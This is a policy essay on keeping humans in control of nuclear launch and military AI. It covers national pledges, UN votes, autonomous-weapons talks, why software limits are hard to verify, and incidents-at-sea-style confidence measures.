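Most nuclear pledges require governments to give up little, because leaders already wanted to keep the launch decision. According to McGuire, for example, Pentagon officials let the 2022 sentence through because it seemed unimportant, so it is poor evidence that they gave up something they wanted. The pledge has since lasted through a change of president and gained support in Congress, which suggests that it reflects a broad American consensus.

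Governments also have reasons to overstate or understate human control. A state that wants to calm its rivals may exaggerate it, while North Korea's law could deter an attack even if no working system existed behind it. A government's silence is not reliable evidence either, since the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

Actions that require heavy spending or sacrifice usually reveal more about a state's position than its statements do. The Pentagon's willingness to lose a supplier is strong evidence that it wants freedom in using conventional weapons. Russia's investment in Poseidon shows that it accepts uncrewed long-range nuclear weapons, whatever it means by a "decisive role" for humans. But even these actions have several possible motives. The Pentagon might have fought just as hard over a contract term that had nothing to do with autonomy.

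### Cases that do not fit

Horowitz predicts that confident nuclear states will avoid dangerous automation and that insecure ones are more likely to adopt it. The United States, Britain and France fit the first part well, and North Korea's law fits the second. Russia fits the prediction only if its leaders feel much less secure than they appear. China and Pakistan have had more reason to worry about their second strikes than the Western powers have, but there is no public sign that either has automated retaliation.

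Regime type does not cleanly divide the states either. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that have adopted or announced some form of automatic retaliation, while China's leader, also an autocrat, appears to have kept the decision entirely to himself. The pattern does not hold in conventional war, because the United States, Israel and India, all nuclear-armed, used AI for targeting even though none of them faced conquest by the enemy it was fighting.

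A narrower explanation, which fits more of the nuclear cases, is that leaders may turn to automatic retaliation when they fear decapitation and distrust the people who would act after their deaths. The Soviet leadership feared a sudden attack, rejected pre-delegation to its generals and built Perimeter. Kim has similar fears and ordered a strike in advance. Britain also worries about decapitation but trusts its submarine commanders, and Pakistan's army would largely be relying on its own officers. China is hard to explain this way unless its leaders fear a decapitation strike less than Kim does.

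With so few cases, it is easy to find an explanation after the fact that fits them but is wrong. North Korea may provide a better test. If Kim came to fear an attack more and still distrusted his generals, this explanation would predict a system that relies on sensors and prepared orders. If he instead gave several officers real launch authority, distrust would matter less than the explanation implies.

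## Agreements on human control and the problem of checking them

A government that promises on its own to keep humans in command can drop the promise without breaking a commitment to another state. A joint statement is a little harder to abandon. Several now exist, but they differ in how much human control they call for, and none provides for inspections.

### The joint statements

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Biden and Xi made a narrower statement when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*).

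Two months earlier, a summit on military AI in Seoul had produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document that about 60 states endorsed. Its sentence on nuclear weapons closely follows the 2022 formula. China did not endorse the Blueprint, so it has accepted only the narrower wording. Pakistan endorsed it. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) call this a notable exception to Pakistan's habit of discussing military AI without mentioning nuclear weapons.

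The United States also tried to put a sentence on human control into a broader declaration on military AI in 2023, but dropped it while seeking other states' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that insisting on a human decision might make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a person ordered it, though they did not want machines in charge either.

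### What the words cover

The table traces a warning from the sensor to the launch under one reading of each formula, to show how the two differ.

| What a state might do | Human control over "the decision" | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" it |
|---|---|---|
| Let software discard radar tracks before an officer sees them | Allowed | Depends on whether filtering is "critical" |
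| Let software assess the whole attack and recommend a response | Allowed | Hard to justify without human checks |
| Let software order the launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Replace the launch crews with machines | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Switch on a system that can launch later without a new order | Arguable | Probably forbidden |

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, describes the second case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). Machines handle every step from the satellites to a confident recommendation, which the leader then approves or rejects. The leader is technically in the loop but has only the information the machines supply. The Biden–Xi wording would permit this arrangement.

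It would also allow a ruler to replace the crews who might refuse his order. The last row is more doubtful, because a government could claim that switching on automated retaliation is itself a human decision. The 2022 formula leaves less room for that claim because it also requires human involvement in carrying out the decision.

However, the wider formula depends heavily on the word "critical", and Su and colleagues find that no state has fully set out which actions it covers. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "integral" to the command's mission. Analysis can be integral to a command's work without being critical to a president's decision, but outsiders cannot tell where the Pentagon draws that line.

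States must therefore choose between a clear promise that covers little and a broad one that each government can interpret for itself. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do, though he admits that they lack firm definitions. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might require an officer to compare the original readings from two independent sensors before any attack warning reaches the leader. States would know what they had agreed to, even if they disagreed about whether the rule was wise.

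### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly began to consider military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). On 1 December 2025 it adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution goes further than the joint statements because it demands human control and oversight of the command systems themselves. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they will maintain that control. Like most Assembly resolutions, it has no legal force.

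The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state was in favour. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, gives some of their reasons. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. The three Western powers complained that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan thought it overlooked risks outside the command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose.

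These votes are poor evidence that the nine nuclear states want machines to launch their weapons. Britain and France had already promised much of what the resolution calls for, and its text quotes their promise. A government can sincerely support human control and still not want 118 other states to define it. If that explains the votes, the nuclear states will resist detailed rules even where they agree with the principle.

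The United States did change its position on a broader resolution about military AI. It voted for the resolution in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. It led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting the UN had organised, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

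States without nuclear weapons also raised the subject of AI while preparing for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One group, which included Austria, warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation" in a paper that Su and colleagues quote. Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty limiting the size of the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Those two governments know how to count missiles but could not keep a treaty limiting them, so they are unlikely to agree soon on a treaty about software.

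### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules.

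The conference did not accept their proposal. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that participants agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

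The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, which helps explain the result. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states have backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors. Such a treaty might shape opinion and export rules, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale.

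The talks have produced some useful detail about what control could mean. According to a 2024 UN report, summarised by Su and colleagues, states think an operator should be able to limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, change the mission, and switch the weapon off. Under this standard, a ship's captain could turn on automatic missile defence for an hour, but a drone could not hunt for targets across a whole province for a week with nobody able to recall it. An outside observer, however, would struggle to establish which of these abilities an operator really has.

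### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the prohibited Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Because the two missiles' warheads were arranged differently, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this case to show that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts from either side can confirm, and finds no equivalent for AI.

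Suppose two states agree that a human must approve every target their drones attack. An inspector can't verify this by counting the drones at an airbase, because the only difference between a drone that needs approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting.

The inspector therefore asks to see the software. The owner has good reason to refuse, since the code might reveal how to jam or deceive the drones. If the owner agrees, the inspector still has to confirm that the drones contain the same code. The inspector could do this by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from a program that change if anyone alters it, but only if the inspector trusts the device that computes them.

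Then the inspector has to work out what the software would do. In a conventional program, an expert may be able to read a rule such as "wait for approval" in the code. A system trained on data stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, and Lin notes that people generally can't translate these into understandable rules. Researchers are trying to, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. The approval rule would be easier to find if it were in ordinary code outside the trained system, but a hidden instruction elsewhere could bypass it.

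Even if the inspector solves all these problems, the result is valid only until the next software update. If 50 of 1,000 drones secretly had an autonomous mode and the inspector could recognise it, a random check of 60 drones would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if the owner kept the autonomous software on a server and installed it after the inspector left, even a check of all 1,000 drones would find nothing. Random checks work better for missiles because building 50 missiles takes much longer than installing software.

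Better AI would make some of this checking easier. It might help inspectors read code, and the General Assembly's resolution mentions AI's potential for verifying disarmament. But however well inspectors can read the current software, they cannot learn from it what the owner will install later.

Physical barriers are more promising. If a state stores its nuclear warheads in a separate building from its missiles, no program can launch a nuclear attack until people have brought the two together, and inspectors could confirm the separation. But separation slows retaliation and makes the arsenal easier to destroy in a surprise attack. A state that feels secure can tolerate this, but one that fears losing everything in the first hour cannot. Separate storage also can't work for missile submarines on patrol, which have to carry their warheads.

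### Lin's case against expecting agreements

Lin concludes that nuclear states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI. His main concern is AI that would help one state destroy another's nuclear forces, for example by finding submarines. Each state would gain if its rivals gave up such tools, but compliance would be harder to check than in nuclear arms control. Satellites could detect Soviet silo construction and missile tests, whereas AI development happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Even inspectors on site would need to see the code actually running, and a state determined to cheat could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. Lin therefore calls any limit on AI for nuclear command, or for any other military use, "fundamentally unverifiable".

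A state that signed would also give up useful technology without knowing whether its rival had done the same. This argument holds even if AI is reliable, and it becomes stronger as AI improves, because an honest state gives up more and a dishonest one gains more.

Lin treats the dangers of a state's own AI differently. A government that puts unreliable software into its own warning system endangers itself, and it can reduce that danger without anyone else's agreement. He thinks states are much better placed to manage such risks through self-restraint. For instance, they can begin with uses where errors do little harm or where people have time to review the output.

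### When a pledge can hold without inspection

That distinction suggests a reason for less pessimism about agreements. Most leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves anyway, and a state that can reliably retaliate after an attack gains little by automating that decision. If both governments prefer human command whatever the other does, neither needs to inspect the other, and the Biden–Xi statement can last even though nobody can check compliance.

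A pledge of this kind does less than a treaty that changes behaviour, but it has some value. It signals to a rival's planners that they need not prepare for a machine in command, and it gives officials at home an argument against a later proposal to automate it. It also makes a public reversal more noticeable.

The reply fails for states that have a strong reason to automate. Saltini and Pan expect states that see themselves at a strategic disadvantage to accept higher risks from AI in return for faster decisions. North Korea advertises automatic retaliation as a deterrent, so it could not sincerely promise human command without giving up that threat. Such states are therefore the least likely to make or keep pledges of human control, though their pledges would matter most.

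It also fails for most conventional forces. Where the faster side destroys the slower one, each army wants to automate whatever its rival automates, so a pledge that builds trust does not help. An agreement would have to detect and penalize cheating, so Lin's objection applies here too.

Some governments fall between these cases and would keep humans in command if they expected their rivals to do the same. Suppose one such government requires at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will keep humans in command, and now puts that chance at 40 percent. The rival then signs a pledge. A sincere rival would certainly sign, but one that planned to automate might still sign 80 percent of the time, because a false promise could persuade others to hold back. The government's estimate should therefore rise only to about 45 percent, which is still below its threshold, so it automates.

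If inspectors could expose half of the false pledges without ever accusing an honest state, a pledge that survived inspection would raise the estimate to 62.5 percent, which would be enough. Lin may be right that nobody can verify limits on AI with high confidence, but in this situation a mediocre check could still change what a government does. The check has to catch some cheats, though, and catching even half is an ambitious goal because software can change overnight.

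### Agreeing on conduct instead of software

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. States could agree on a rule about what their machines visibly do, which others could check without knowing what the software contains.

American and Soviet warships had been harassing one another at close range, with several collisions, before the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. They agreed that ships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks, and that the two navies would meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and each side could see whether the other complied without inspections.

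A similar agreement for autonomous systems could set a minimum distance between rival drones. Two swarms 300 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 30 metres per second, would meet in five seconds. At ten kilometres they would need nearly three minutes, which is still short but long enough for an officer to call off a swarm. The distance would allow this time even if both swarms were fully autonomous, and a breach would be visible on radar.

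The agreement could also bar autonomous weapons from attacking particular targets. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the attack could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. States could promise that only a person may order an attack on a satellite. They couldn't verify in advance that others would keep the promise, but each would have a reason to comply, because a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

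The naval model has limits. It was made for peacetime, and two states at war would not keep their swarms ten kilometres apart. Ships also had captains who could explain what they had done, whereas after an incident between drones, a government might not know why its machine fired, or might blame the software for a provocation it had ordered. An agreement could require both sides to preserve the machines' records and hand over the relevant part, but a government could edit the records first. Repeated "malfunctions" that always helped the same side would still suggest that they were deliberate.

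Notification is simpler. A state could announce that it will test a swarm in a certain area, so that its neighbours do not mistake the test for an attack. The neighbours could then check whether the test matched the announcement. In a crisis, a state could warn that its weapons in an area will fire without further approval. A true warning might save lives, but a state could also bluff to keep its rivals out of a piece of sea without deploying any weapons there. Announcing every software update would be almost useless, because there would be too many updates and nobody could check them.

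### Sharing safety methods

States can also exchange methods for preventing accidents. Su and colleagues cite past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Helping a rival install these locks made both sides safer. Governments could also share ways of testing warning software, or compare which uses of AI they consider destabilising, without revealing their systems.

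Saltini and Pan propose a more ambitious version, borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power stations. The United States and China would agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, instead of requiring a human at a certain point. Engineers would then estimate whether a design met that limit by tracing each way an accident could happen.

Suppose AI produces false evidence of an attack once every ten years. Other systems fail to correct it in 1 case in 1,000, operators then miss it in 1 in 100, and the leader acts on it in 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100 million per year, well below the limit. If the operators come to trust the software and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2 million per year, and the design no longer meets the limit.

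This method shows where a human check matters and how much. But the inputs are guesses, especially those about frightened people in a crisis, and experience can't confirm the result. If the true risk were ten times the limit, there would still be a 37 percent chance of going a million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify such risks with confidence. Each side would also have to trust its rival's figures, so the target would be no easier to verify than a promise of human control.

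The target would not necessarily protect human command either. It applies whether or not a person is in the loop, so if machines made fewer mistakes than officers, a government could meet it more easily by removing the officers. Exchanging safety methods makes accidents less likely, which is good for both sides, but it also weakens one of governments' main reasons for keeping people in command.
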